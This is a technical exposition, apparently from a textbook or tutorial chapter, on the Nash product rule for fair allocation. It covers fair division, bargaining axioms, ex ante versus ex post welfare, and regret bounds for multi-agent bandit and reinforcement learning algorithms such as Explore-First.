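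Every allocation with the largest product is provably both Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good. A user of Spliddit, a fair-division website, once entered three people and five goods, with everyone valuing every good equally. The site's method at the time gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others, who would still envy the first person if one of the three goods were removed. The product of that allocation is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, while giving two people two goods each and the third person one raises it to 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. Spliddit switched to the product rule in May 2016.

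To prove the theorem for a positive product, suppose Ann would still envy Bob after the removal of any one good from his bundle. Let U be Ann's value for her own bundle and V her value for Bob's. Among the goods in Bob's bundle that Ann values, pick the one with the lowest ratio of Bob's value to Ann's, and let x be her value for it. Her remaining envy means that V > U + x. Giving up this good costs Bob at most a fraction x/V of his utility, while Ann gains a fraction x/U. Moving it to Ann therefore multiplies the product by at least

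(1 − x/V)(1 + x/U) = 1 + x(V − U − x)/(UV),

which is greater than 1. So the original allocation didn't have the largest product.

Letting people take turns choosing goods also prevents envy beyond one good, but can leave trades that would benefit everyone involved. The theorem assumes that a bundle's value to a person is the sum of the values of its goods. Caragiannis and colleagues show that under some more general valuations, including some where goods are worth more together, sometimes no allocation both prevents envy beyond one good and leaves no such trades.

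### Moving the zero

Adding a constant to one agent's utilities also leaves that agent's preferences unchanged, but it can change the best policy. Suppose agent 1 gets 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and agent 2 gets the reverse. The product p₁(1 − p₁) is largest at p₁ = 0.5. If one adds a constant c to both of agent 2's utilities, the product becomes

p₁(1 − p₁ + c),

which is largest at p₁ = (1 + c)/2 for c between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the first arm gets 75% of the rounds. With c = 1, it gets all of them. Agent 2 loses rounds because, measured from the new zero, the same loss is a smaller percentage of its utility.

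In bargaining, there is a natural zero because something definite happens if the talks fail. A conference that chooses a review format for three communities has several candidates, and they lead to different policies:

| Zero point for each community | Long reviews | Quick reviews | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of 0 in the original table | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| That community's worst format | 5% | 28% | 67% |
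| Current practice | 100% if now in use | 100% if now in use | 100% if now in use |

The first two choices make little difference here, but the third, current practice, has a large effect. Whichever format the conference uses now, any change would make at least one community worse off, so if nobody may fall below the zero point, the format can never change. Using current practice as the zero point makes sense if each community has a right to it, but otherwise it only protects whoever the present rules happen to favour.

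The guarantees also depend on the zero point. With two agents, an agent who gets 0.50 from one arm and 0.51 from another is guaranteed 0.255, which is no protection because the agent gets at least 0.50 whichever arm is chosen.

Unlike the product rule, the sum requires utilities in comparable units but does not require a zero point for each agent. Adding a constant to one agent's utilities raises the total of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Ng (1999) points out in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that the zero point is irrelevant for utilitarianism as long as the set of people is fixed.

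### Utilities at or below zero

The product is not a sensible objective when utilities can be negative. If two agents each have a utility of −3, the product is 9, but if each has a utility of 1, the product is only 1, so maximising it would select the outcome that is worse for both. Moulin restricts his p-means to positive utilities, and most work on bandits assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If a medical treatment can do harm, a researcher can add a constant to make all the rewards positive, but this changes the zero point, with the effects described above.

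If every available outcome leaves at least one agent with zero utility, every product is zero and all the outcomes tie. Randomisation removes most of these cases, because a lottery over all the arms gives positive expected utility to every agent who can benefit from any of them. If an agent gets zero from every arm, the learner can leave that agent out of the product without harming them.

For choices without lotteries, Caragiannis and colleagues break ties in two stages. They first find the largest set of people who can all have positive utility at once, then maximise the product within that set. The others get nothing. If three people want the same two goods, one person gets neither, and the method doesn't determine who. Because the number of people above zero takes priority over how far above zero they are, an option that gives six of ten people 0.01 each beats one that gives five of them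 1 each.

Avoiding zeros can distort the choice even when there is no tie. One version of an example from Fain and colleagues has twenty people and ten yes-or-no decisions. Each of the first ten people cares about a different decision and gets 1 if the answer is yes. Each of the other ten gets 1 from every no and 0.1 from every yes. A single no would leave someone with nothing, so the product rule selects yes on all ten decisions, and everyone gets 1. The second group is half the population, and its members would get 10 each if every answer were no. Half of that is 5, well above the 1 they receive, so this outcome is far from the core.

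If the group may randomise, the product rule chooses yes on each decision with probability 5/9. The second group's members then get exactly 5 each, and the first group's members about 0.56. Without lotteries, Fain and colleagues suggest rescaling utilities so that each person's most valuable single item is worth 1, then adding 1 to everyone's total before multiplying. This brings the result close to the core for decisions of this kind. In the example, however, the adjusted rule chooses no every time, which leaves the first group with nothing.

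### Ignoring differences in need

Utilitarians can object that scale invariance discards the most important information. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that under the product rule a perhaps barely noticeable change for someone with very low welfare can outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, raising one agent's utility from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the product, so the rule would justify lowering another's from 1 to 0.51.

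The 1/N guarantee partly answers this objection. If the learner can use lotteries, the best policy leaves an agent at 0.001 only if that agent could never get more than N × 0.001. But a utilitarian can still object that the rule may spend many rounds on an agent who can gain very little.

Whether this is a defect depends on whether units of utility can be compared between people. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) calls comparisons of absolute utility between individuals meaningless, because preferences over lotteries don't determine the unit of utility. Moulin thinks comparability depends on the problem. One can compare how far people live from a fire station, or how much of a vitamin they need, but there is no common scale for their enjoyment of cake or art.

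*Beyond Pareto Optimality* (Ng, 1982) argues that judgements about distribution require interpersonal comparisons of utility. Ng's 1999 paper holds that utility derived from lotteries is the same as comparable subjective utility, except that its zero is undetermined. If he is right, utilities derived from lotteries are enough to apply the sum but not the product, which needs a zero point. His *From separability to unweighted sum* (2000) starts from the premise that social welfare is a separable function of individual utilities. The product also satisfies this premise, since its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of individual utilities, so Ng needs a further axiom to reach the unweighted sum.

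Ignoring units is most troubling in one-off decisions. Suppose two people need the same machine today, and it is worth 10 to one and 1 to the other. If the first person gets it with probability p₁, the product is 10p₁(1 − p₁), which is largest when a fair coin decides. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) acknowledges this problem but supports the product for resources that people share repeatedly, because the rule can then take account of how each person's own needs vary over time. Suppose the two people take turns having an urgent day, when the machine is worth 10 to them and 1 to the other. Daily coin tosses give both an average of 2.75 a day. Giving the machine to whoever has the urgent day gives both an average of 5, and so a higher product, whatever units the two people use.

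### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Nash defended the independence condition by imagining two people who agree on a fair bargain when many are possible. They should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the others, and this promise shouldn't change the bargain. But Nakamura (2025) notes in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* that bargaining theorists have long criticised the condition.

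If two people can divide one unit of utility in any way, Nash's solution is (0.5, 0.5). If the second person can no longer get more than 0.5, the solution stays the same. Critics object to this because she now gets the most she could hope for, while the first person gets only half of his maximum. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different unique solution from a different set of four axioms. It gives both people the same fraction of their largest possible gain, which in this example is about (0.67, 0.33).

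Any rule that always picks the highest option in a fixed ranking satisfies Nash's independence condition. If a learner abandons the condition, arms it never uses affect its choice, so it has to estimate their rewards well even if it has no other reason to pull them.

Weaker versions of independence lead to different rules. *Rational Bargaining* requires independence only when removing options leaves each agent's highest possible utility unchanged. The resulting rule divides each agent's utility by that agent's maximum and adds the results. The choice of units doesn't affect this rule either, but the rule doesn't protect minorities. In the earlier example, where all ten agents have a maximum of 1, it would give four of them nothing.

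*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* keeps scale invariance and efficiency but weakens independence in another way. The resulting solutions still compare outcomes by changes in the logarithms of utilities, but a higher product may not be enough for a change to count as an improvement. Several outcomes may therefore remain acceptable. For example, an arbitrator might accept (5, 5) even when (4, 7), which has a higher product, is available.

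## Random outcomes: taking the expectation before or after the product

So far, a policy's score has been the product of the agents' expected utilities. One could instead multiply the utilities the agents actually receive, and then take the expectation. Suppose Ann and Bob both want one indivisible prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it, and a fair coin decides. Each has an expected utility of 1/2, so the product of expected utilities is 1/4. But one of them always gets nothing, so the expected product of their actual utilities is 0.

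Write Xᵢ for the utility that agent i actually receives, so that uᵢ = E[Xᵢ]. *Ex ante* Nash welfare is E[X₁] × … × E[X_N], and *ex post* Nash welfare is E[X₁ × … × X_N]. If Ann and Bob could also have 0.4 each for certain, the two versions would disagree:

| | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for the prize | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 each for certain | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Both versions have awkward consequences. Ann and Bob would each rather have an even chance of 1 than a certain 0.4, so the ex post rule overrides a unanimous preference when it picks the certain option, and it would still pick that option if it gave them only 0.01 each. The ex ante rule ignores how unequal the result can be. If Ann and Bob have ten identical goods to share, tossing a coin for all ten scores the same as giving each five.

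### Harsanyi, Diamond and the value of a coin toss

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem implies that any version of the product has some drawback of this kind. As Epstein and Segal describe it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), the theorem assumes that individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Utilitarians never have to choose between ex ante and ex post, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

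The ex post product violates the assumption about indifference. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the coin toss for the prize and a coin toss that gives them either 1 each or 0 each, but the expected product is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

The ex ante product violates *independence*, an axiom of expected utility theory. Independence implies that if giving the prize to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, then tossing a coin between them is no better than either. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that handing Ann the prize gives Bob no chance, while a coin toss treats them equally. The ex ante product is 1/4 for the coin toss and 0 for either gift, so it ranks the coin toss higher, in line with Diamond's view. The ex post product is 0 for all three.

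Epstein and Segal support Diamond with a court case. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. The judge's reasons included protection against partiality, which is a separate argument from fairness, because a lottery could be worth holding just because officials can't be trusted to choose impartially.

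One objection to Diamond is that if a coin toss is better than giving the prize to Ann, it should still be better after Ann has won the first toss, so society would keep tossing forever. Epstein and Segal reply that the first toss changes the situation because Bob has had his chance. In a footnote, they test this reply on the product of utilities. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and both units together are worth 3.

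The best plan ex ante is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then 5 + 2 = 7. After the toss, the winner would have a utility of 12 and the loser 2, for a product of 24. Giving all the money to the loser would raise the product to 10 × 3 = 30, so a planner who maximises the product again after the toss will abandon the equal split. If the planner always does this, each person's expected utility falls to 6.5.

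The planner can avoid this by adding to each person's utility what they would have had if the coin had landed the other way. The winner would have had 2 and the loser 12, so the original plan scores (12 + 2)(2 + 12) = 196, while giving the loser all the money scores (10 + 2)(3 + 12) = 180. The same correction stops the repeated tossing. After Ann wins the prize, letting her keep it scores (1 + 0)(0 + 1) = 1, and tossing again scores 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

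This makes the ex ante view consistent over time, but the loser's needs now count for less because of an earlier chance of winning. Anyone who thinks only actual outcomes matter will find that hard to accept.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, raised a different objection, which Epstein and Segal quote. He argued that the accidents of birth and life history are already a lottery, and asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer. His example was a policy that randomly reallocates genes among people, which few would consider an improvement. Epstein and Segal agree about the genes. They think a lottery helps only when society is indifferent between the options, and it may no longer be indifferent once the natural lottery has been decided. This answers the example but leaves open when the relevant lottery began, so a planner could defend almost any inequality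 by saying that everyone had an equal chance before birth.

Epstein and Segal's axioms do not lead to the product in general. They require that when society is indifferent between two options and individuals are not, a fair coin is the best lottery over the two. Suppose two listeners like one radio station and a third listener likes another. Playing either station all day gives a product of 0, so the options tie, but the ex ante product is largest when the pair's station is chosen with probability 2/3 rather than 1/2. Defenders of the product can reply that the options tie because each leaves someone with nothing, which does not imply that the two sides have equal claims.

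*Fair Bias* (Segal, 2004) considers unequal claims. It compares the product of utilities with the sum of their square roots and finds the sum more intuitive. For the machine worth 10 to one person and 1 to another, maximising the sum of the square roots of expected utilities gives the first person a 10/11 chance of receiving it, while maximising the product gives each person an equal chance. However, the sum requires both people's utilities to be measured in a common unit.

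### Lotteries that are fair before and after the draw

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020) look for lotteries over indivisible goods that give everyone a fair chance and also avoid very unfair results. In one of their examples, with names added here, Ann values a lamp at 1 and a desk at 2, while Bob values the lamp at 1 and the desk at 3. Without a lottery, giving Ann the lamp and Bob the desk maximises the product, so Ann gets the lamp every time if the same choice recurs each week.

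| Method | Ann expects | Bob expects | Ex ante product | Ex post product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp to Ann, desk to Bob | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coin decides who gets the desk, the other gets the lamp | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lamp to Ann, desk to Ann with probability 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.375 | 2.25 |

The last row has the largest ex ante product. It gives both people at least as much expected utility as the coin toss, but it leaves Bob with nothing a quarter of the time. The coin toss always gives each person one item, so removing one item from the other person's bundle eliminates any envy.

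Freeman and colleagues prove that there is always a lottery that is envy-free ex ante and envy-free up to one good ex post. In each stage of their algorithm, all the agents "eat" their favourite remaining goods at the same speed until each has eaten one good's worth. The fractions eaten become probabilities, and a lottery with those probabilities gives each agent one whole good. The agents repeat this until no goods remain.

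Nobody envies another agent's chances in any stage, because everyone always eats their favourite available good. Ex post, each agent values the good they receive in one stage at least as much as anything handed out later, so ignoring the other agent's first good removes any envy. The algorithm is convenient because it needs only each agent's ranking of the goods, but it can waste value for the same reason. In the example, both people rank the desk first, so the algorithm tosses the coin even though the desk matters more to Bob.

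This waste is sometimes unavoidable. Giving Ann the desk and Bob the lamp yields utilities of 2 and 1, but giving Ann the lamp and half the desk, and Bob the other half, would yield 2 and 1.5. If a lottery must exclude outcomes that fractional trades like this could improve, as well as outcomes that leave envy that removing one good would not eliminate, then Ann gets the lamp every time, and her utility stays below 1.5, half the value she places on the two goods together.

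*Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) cites a later result that avoids this conflict when every value in the table is one of the same two numbers. There is then a lottery that is envy-free ex ante, and each of its outcomes is efficient even when fractional trades are allowed and leaves no envy once *any* one good is removed from the other bundle.

For general values, Freeman and colleagues keep efficiency and relax the ex post condition. They start with the shares that maximise the ex ante product and turn them into a lottery over whole goods. If one agent envies another after the draw, adding one good to the envious agent's bundle and removing one from the other's ends the envy. They also show that any rule meeting two conditions always chooses shares with the largest ex ante product. The first is that duplicating every agent and every good leaves the shares unchanged.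 The second is that no group could do better with a proportional share of what any other group receives.

### Correlation between agents

How far the ex ante and ex post products differ depends on whether the agents tend to do well at the same time. For two agents,

E[X₁X₂] = E[X₁] E[X₂] + Cov(X₁, X₂),

where the covariance is positive if high utilities tend to coincide and negative if one agent's gain tends to be the other's loss. If utilities are independent, the covariance is zero and the two products are equal. With more agents, independence between all of them has the same effect. In each of these lotteries, both agents have an even chance of 1 and otherwise get 0:

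| | Ex ante product | Expected product | Expected geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, one winner | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate coin for each agent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One coin, both win or both lose | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The geometric mean of the expected utilities is 0.5 in every row, so independence does not make it equal to the expected geometric mean. The expected geometric mean is never the larger of the two, because the geometric mean is concave and, by Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is at most its value at the average.

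The choice between product and geometric mean therefore affects ex post rankings, although it makes no difference for fixed outcomes. The last lottery in the table has a higher expected product than a certain 0.6 for each agent (0.5 versus 0.36), even though both agents would prefer the certain 0.6. The certain option has the higher expected geometric mean (0.6 versus 0.5).

In a bandit problem, drawing an arm at random correlates the agents' rewards, even if their rewards from each arm are independent, because all agents receive the same arm. In the conference example, the lottery with 22% quick reviews and 78% compromise has an ex ante product of about 0.153. Its expected product is 0.22 × 0.112 + 0.78 × 0.150 = 0.142, less than the 0.150 from using the compromise every year.

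More generally, a lottery over arms averages their expected products, so it never scores higher than the best single arm. An ex post learner could therefore treat the product of each round's rewards as a single agent's reward and use a standard bandit algorithm. This would be much simpler, but it couldn't rank policies in the example with ten agents and two arms, where some agents get nothing in every round and every policy scores 0.

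### Random rewards and unknown means

A learner is also uncertain about the mean rewards. More data reduces this uncertainty but not the randomness of the outcomes themselves. Suppose an arm always gives 1 to the same agent and 0 to the other, and the learner considers each agent equally likely to be the one who gets 1. Under the learner's beliefs, each agent's expected reward is 0.5, the same as if a fair coin decided who got the 1 in each round. Over a hundred rounds, however, the coin would give each agent about 50, while this arm would give one agent 100 and the other nothing. The ex ante product in bandit research uses the true means μ, so it is 0 for this arm however uncertain the learner is.

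The learner has to estimate that product from data. Hossain and colleagues note that when a learner pulls each arm a fixed number of times, its estimate of the Nash product is unbiased for any fixed policy, provided all the estimated means are independent and unbiased. This follows because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations.

The estimated geometric mean is too low on average, again by Jensen's inequality. Suppose an arm pays each of two agents 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently, so that the true product is 0.25 and the true geometric mean is 0.5. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimates are:

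| Pulls | Estimated product | Estimated geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.486 |

The product loses this advantage if the agents' rewards are correlated. If both agents always get the same reward, the product estimated from n pulls averages 0.25 + 0.25/n, which is 0.275 after ten pulls. Using different rounds to estimate each agent's mean would remove the bias, but each estimate would use fewer observations.

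Even with independent estimates, the result holds only for a policy fixed before seeing the data. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated product tends to pick one whose product it has overestimated, so the highest estimate is on average at least as large as the true maximum, and usually larger.

### Welfare in each round or over many rounds

When the same agents take part in many rounds, one can compute welfare in each round or once at the end, from each agent's average utility. Suppose a learner alternates between giving Ann 1 and Bob 0 and giving Ann 0 and Bob 1. The product of their utilities is 0 in every round, but after an even number of rounds each has averaged 0.5, and the product of the averages is 0.25. Giving both 0.4 in every round scores 0.16 on either measure, so it is better on the first and worse on the second. Neither policy involves chance, so choosing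 between these measures is separate from choosing between ex ante and ex post welfare.

The two choices interact if a coin decides each round. After T rounds, the expected product of Ann's and Bob's average utilities is

1/4 − 1/(4T).

This is 0 after one round, 0.125 after two and 0.167 after three, so from the third round on the coin beats a constant 0.4 each even ex post. After a hundred rounds it is 0.2475, and the ex ante and ex post values are almost equal. Diamond's dispute with Harsanyi therefore matters most for decisions people face once or a few times, such as who gets a donated organ.

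Each person's total reward is a good measure if a gain in one round can make up for a loss in another. That may be true for a community that gets its preferred review format every other year, but not for someone who gets food only every other week. Most multi-agent bandit algorithms use a per-round regret, which takes the ex ante product of each round's policy. This regret would penalise a learner for strict alternation but not for tossing a fair coin in every round, although alternation divides the rewards at least as evenly. If each round serves a different person, there are no personal totals, and Nash regret takes the product across rounds instead.

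### When choices change later options

*Reinforcement learning* extends the bandit problem to cases where an action affects what the learner can do next. The learner observes a *state*, such as a delivery van's location, and chooses an action that yields rewards and leads to a new state. An *episode* is a sequence of such steps, and a policy now specifies how to act in each state. Since each agent's rewards add up over an episode, researchers usually multiply the agents' totals for the episode.

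Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the expected geometric mean of these totals. They choose this ex post objective because a policy can look fair on average but be unfair in every episode. Under this objective, the best action may depend on what each agent has already received. For example, an assistant buying dessert for a household with different tastes may need to consider whose favourite it bought last week.

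In their example, chance gives one of N agents a reward of 1. The learner then picks one agent to leave out and gives 1 to everyone else. A learner with a record of the first reward leaves out the agent who received it, so everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. Without that record, a learner that uses only the current state picks the same agent with probability 1/N. If it picks anyone else, that agent ends with 0 and the geometric mean is 0, so the expected geometric mean is 1/N.

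The ex ante objective would not penalise this failure. If the forgetful learner picks uniformly at random, each agent expects 1/N from the first step and 1 − 1/N from the second. Each agent's expected total is therefore 1, which gives a perfect score, even though with ten agents someone gets nothing in 90% of episodes.

The ex post objective is also harder to maximise. Fan and colleagues show this by treating the division of indivisible goods as a reinforcement learning problem in which each step presents one good and the action decides who gets it. Approximating the best division to within some constant factor is known to be hard, so finding a good policy must be hard too, even when nothing is random. An efficient method does exist for maximising the geometric mean of expected totals.

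The Welfare Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of each agent's estimated future rewards for every state and action. It adds these estimates to the rewards each agent has received so far in the episode, then takes the action whose totals give the highest welfare. Agents who have received little therefore get priority.

Fan and colleagues argue that the table converges because each update brings any two tables closer together. But an update can move two tables further apart when the products for two actions are nearly equal. Suppose one table predicts future rewards of (1, 4.01) and (4, 1) for two actions, and another predicts (1, 4) and (4, 1.01). Corresponding entries differ by at most 0.01, but the first table's update uses (1, 4.01) and the second's uses (4, 1.01), which differ by 3 in each entry. The argument therefore doesn't establish convergence in general, and they do not claim that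 the limit would be optimal.

The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated taxi task, each agent is a route, and the taxi can carry one passenger at a time. Welfare Q-learning had the highest average geometric mean over 50 runs and the second-highest total reward. Maximising a weighted sum of the rewards gave the highest total but the lowest geometric mean, because no choice of weights led the taxi to serve every route. Serving one route for 227 steps before switching to the next worked almost as well as Welfare Q-learning, but this approach did worse in a task where the learner collects three kinds of resources that appear at random places. Learning slowed as the number of agents grew.

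The experiments add a small constant to every total to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This slightly shifts the zero point, so the objective is not exactly the geometric mean.

Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, take the ex ante approach and multiply the agents' expected totals. The learner then needs to know only the state and the step of the episode, not what each agent has received. Mandal and Gan adapt Kaneko and Nakamura's four conditions to this setting and prove that, if every state offers at least four actions, only the product of expected totals satisfies them, up to transformations that preserve its ranking. The minimum violates the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives. A weighted sum that gives more weight to worse-off agents violates only the independence condition.

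This theorem can't settle whether to judge policies ex ante or ex post, because its conditions already compare policies by expected totals. For example, the Pareto condition requires a policy to rank higher if it raises someone's expected total and lowers nobody's. Supporters of the ex post view reject this requirement in the case of Ann, Bob and the coin.

Mandal and Gan also study a learner that doesn't know how actions change the state. After each episode, it works out which models fit the data, and then plans with the one that allows the highest welfare. With T episodes of H steps, S states and K actions, its regret for the product is

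Õ(N H^(N+1) S √(KT)).

For the minimum, the corresponding regret bound is Õ(H² S √(KT)), which does not grow with the number of agents, N. For the product, every learner provably has regret of order N (H/2)^N √(SKT) in some environment, which is again exponential in N.

Much of this difference comes from the scale of the totals. Each total can be as large as H, so the product can reach H^N, which is about 10¹³ for ten agents and twenty steps. Dividing each total by H changes the upper bound to Õ(N H S √(KT)) and the lower bound to N √(SKT) / 2^N. The upper bound then grows only linearly with the number of agents, while the lower bound shrinks once there are more than two. So these results don't show that learning to maximise the product becomes exponentially harder with more agents when the totals are on a fixed scale.

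When the objective is the minimum utility, Mandal and Gan also consider agents who care only about their total utility over all T episodes. The smallest total is at least the sum of each episode's smallest utility, since a different agent may be worst off each time. Regret measured on the totals is therefore never higher than regret summed over episodes, and a second algorithm improves the regret bound to Õ(H S √(KT)).

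A designer who is unsure how much weight to give the worst-off agents may not want to commit to the product. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues (2025) on all p-means with exponents up to 1. Their algorithm produces a set of policies that are close to optimal for these exponents, so the designer can compare policies before choosing one.

The example with ten agents and two arms suggests why such a set might not need to be large. The best policy for an exponent of −1 has a geometric mean of 0.508, which is within 0.5% of the geometric mean of the policy that maximises the product.

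## Exploring first and by chance: the simplest learning algorithms

Hossain and colleagues study how to learn the policy with the largest ex ante Nash product when the mean reward matrix μ is unknown. In each round the learner picks a policy, draws an arm from it and observes all N agents' rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 and are independent across agents and rounds.

Write F(p, μ) for the Nash product of policy p under the table μ, p* for the best policy, and p(t) for the policy of round t. Then

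regret = T × F(p*, μ) − [F(p(1), μ) + … + F(p(T), μ)].

This formula calculates regret from the policy rather than the arm drawn, so a learner that uses p* in every round has no regret, whichever arms it draws. Each round adds at most 1 to the regret.

With one agent, p* always pulls the best arm, and the task is the ordinary bandit problem. Extra agents can't make the worst case easier, because N − 1 of them might get exactly 1 from every arm, which leaves each product equal to the remaining agent's utility. Hossain and colleagues also check that the one-agent proof still works when the learner may choose its arms at random. So for every algorithm, some table causes regret of order at least √(KT).

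One could treat each policy as a separate arm and use an algorithm for infinitely many arms. Jones and colleagues note that the known guarantee for this approach is no better than T^(2/3) and approaches T as K grows. Estimating the table is more efficient because each pull of an arm improves the estimate of the product for every policy that uses that arm.

### Finding the best policy for an estimated table

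The learner estimates μᵢₖ by the average reward that agent i has received from arm k. It then has to find the policy with the largest product under this estimated table, μ̂. It can't check the policies one by one because there are infinitely many.

The algorithm can find the best distribution over arms in polynomial time by maximising the sum of logarithms, as with a known table. That sum is concave because each agent's expected utility uᵢ is linear in the probabilities, and the logarithm of a linear function is concave. The product need not be concave. For example, if two agents both get 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, the product is p₁², where p₁ is the probability of choosing the first arm, and this function curves upwards.

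The slope of the sum of logarithms with respect to pₖ is

μ̂₁ₖ/u₁ + … + μ̂_Nₖ/u_N.

We call this the score of arm k. A simple method starts from any policy that gives everyone positive utility and keeps moving probability towards arms with higher scores. At the best policy, every arm in use has a score of N, and no other arm has a higher one. With the true conference table, the best policy uses quick reviews 22% of the time and the compromise 78%. Both formats then score 3.00, while long reviews score 2.76, so the policy never uses them.

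Many early estimates can be zero. If an agent has not yet received anything from any arm, every policy has an estimated product of zero, and computing the scores requires dividing by zero. Jones and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by rounding very small estimates up to 0.001.

A regret bound for the logarithm of the product would imply one for the product itself, contrary to what Hossain and colleagues say, because two numbers between 0 and 1 are never further apart than their logarithms. But general methods for learning to maximise concave functions do not readily give such a bound, even though the logarithm is concave. The logarithm is minus infinity whenever an agent's expected reward is zero, so one round can cause infinite regret. As Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) point out in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, these methods also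 need to observe the welfare of the chosen policy, whereas here the learner sees only the rewards from one arm.

### How errors in the table affect the product

The learner's regret depends on how far errors in μ̂ can distort the product. Hossain and colleagues rely on a simple lemma. If a₁, …, a_N and b₁, …, b_N all lie between 0 and 1, then

|a₁ × … × a_N − b₁ × … × b_N| ≤ |a₁ − b₁| + … + |a_N − b_N|.

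To prove it, start with the product of the a's and replace one factor at a time, first a₁ by b₁, then a₂ by b₂, and so on. Step i changes the product by |aᵢ − bᵢ| times the other N − 1 factors. Those factors are at most 1, so the step changes the product by at most |aᵢ − bᵢ|. After N steps, the product of the a's has become the product of the b's, and the total change is at most the sum of the steps. For two factors, the steps are

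a₁a₂ − b₁b₂ = (a₁ − b₁)a₂ + b₁(a₂ − b₂).

Suppose every entry of μ̂ is within w of the true mean. An agent's expected utility is a weighted average of that agent's entries, so its estimate is also within w of the true value. By the lemma, the estimated product is within Nw of the true product for every policy at once.

The lemma is nearly exact when all the utilities are close to 1, but otherwise it can be very loose. If ten agents' utilities each rise from 0.50 to 0.51, the product rises by about 0.0002, while the lemma's bound is 0.1. The lemma is false for the geometric mean, as Zhang and colleagues note, because small changes in utilities near zero can change the mean a lot.

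### Explore-First

The simplest algorithm separates exploration from exploitation completely:

1. Pull each arm L times. This takes KL rounds.
2. Average the rewards to get the estimated table μ̂.
3. Compute the policy p̂ with the largest estimated product.
4. Use p̂ in all the remaining rounds.

The only number to choose is L. A larger L makes the estimates more accurate but leaves fewer rounds in which to use them.

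Let w = √(log(NKT)/L). By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one entry of μ̂ is off by more than w is at most 2/(NKT)². There are NK entries, so the chance that any of them is off by more than w is at most 2/T². Even if the learner then lost 1 in each of the T rounds, the expected regret would rise by only 2/T.

Otherwise, the following chain holds:

F(p*, μ) ≤ F(p*, μ̂) + Nw ≤ F(p̂, μ̂) + Nw ≤ F(p̂, μ) + 2Nw.

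The first and last steps use the lemma, and the middle step holds because p̂ has the largest product under μ̂. So each exploitation round loses at most 2Nw. Exploration rounds lose at most 1 each, and the total regret is at most about

KL + 2NT√(log(NKT)/L).

The first term rises with L and the second falls. They are equal when L = (2NT/K)^(2/3) × log(NKT)^(1/3). Substituting this value gives regret of order

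N^(2/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3),

apart from a logarithmic factor. Slivkins derives the same rate for one agent, without the factor N^(2/3).

With three agents, three arms and a million rounds, L is about 40,000. Exploration takes 120,000 rounds, and the bound on total regret is about 240,000. This bound guarantees nothing for the conference table, where the best product is 0.153, because even a learner that scored zero in every round would have a total regret of only 153,000. The bound becomes informative over longer runs, and at a billion rounds it is about 0.027 per round.

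The actual loss is likely to be much smaller than the bound, because the proof assumes a loss of 1 in every exploration round. In the conference example, trying the three formats in turn loses about 0.057 per round on average, or roughly 6,800 over the exploration phase.

### A better bound when there are many agents

The proof allows for the worst case in which all N agents' errors push the product in the same direction. If the agents' rewards are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel. Hossain and colleagues use this to prove a second bound, of order

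N^(1/3) K^(2/3) T^(2/3).

The main tool is McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent random quantities. It applies when no single quantity can change the function's value by much. In this case, the function is the estimated product of utilities under a fixed policy. Changing one agent's rewards from the s-th pull of every arm changes both that agent's estimated utility and the product by at most 1/L. There are NL such groups of rewards, so the inequality implies that the estimated product is usually within about √(N/L) of the true one, whereas the first proof gave a bound of about N/√L.

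This holds for one policy at a time, but the learner chooses p̂ after seeing the data, so the bound has to cover all policies together. Hossain and colleagues place a fine grid over the set of policies, apply the inequality at each grid point, and use the lemma to cover the gaps between points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of arms K, which widens the margin from √(N/L) to about √(NK/L), ignoring logarithms. Balancing this margin against the KL exploration rounds gives the second bound.

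The second bound is better when there are more agents than arms. With 1,000 agents and three arms, it is about seven times smaller, again ignoring logarithms. However, it requires the agents' rewards to be independent, which the first does not. If a shortage of referees gives every research community a bad year at once, the errors in the estimates of their rewards don't cancel.

### Exploring by chance: ε-greedy

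Explore-First needs to know T in advance. If the organisers in the example above planned for a million rounds but stopped after 100,000, they would have done nothing but explore. If they planned for a thousand rounds and continued for a million, they would keep using a policy based on very little data.

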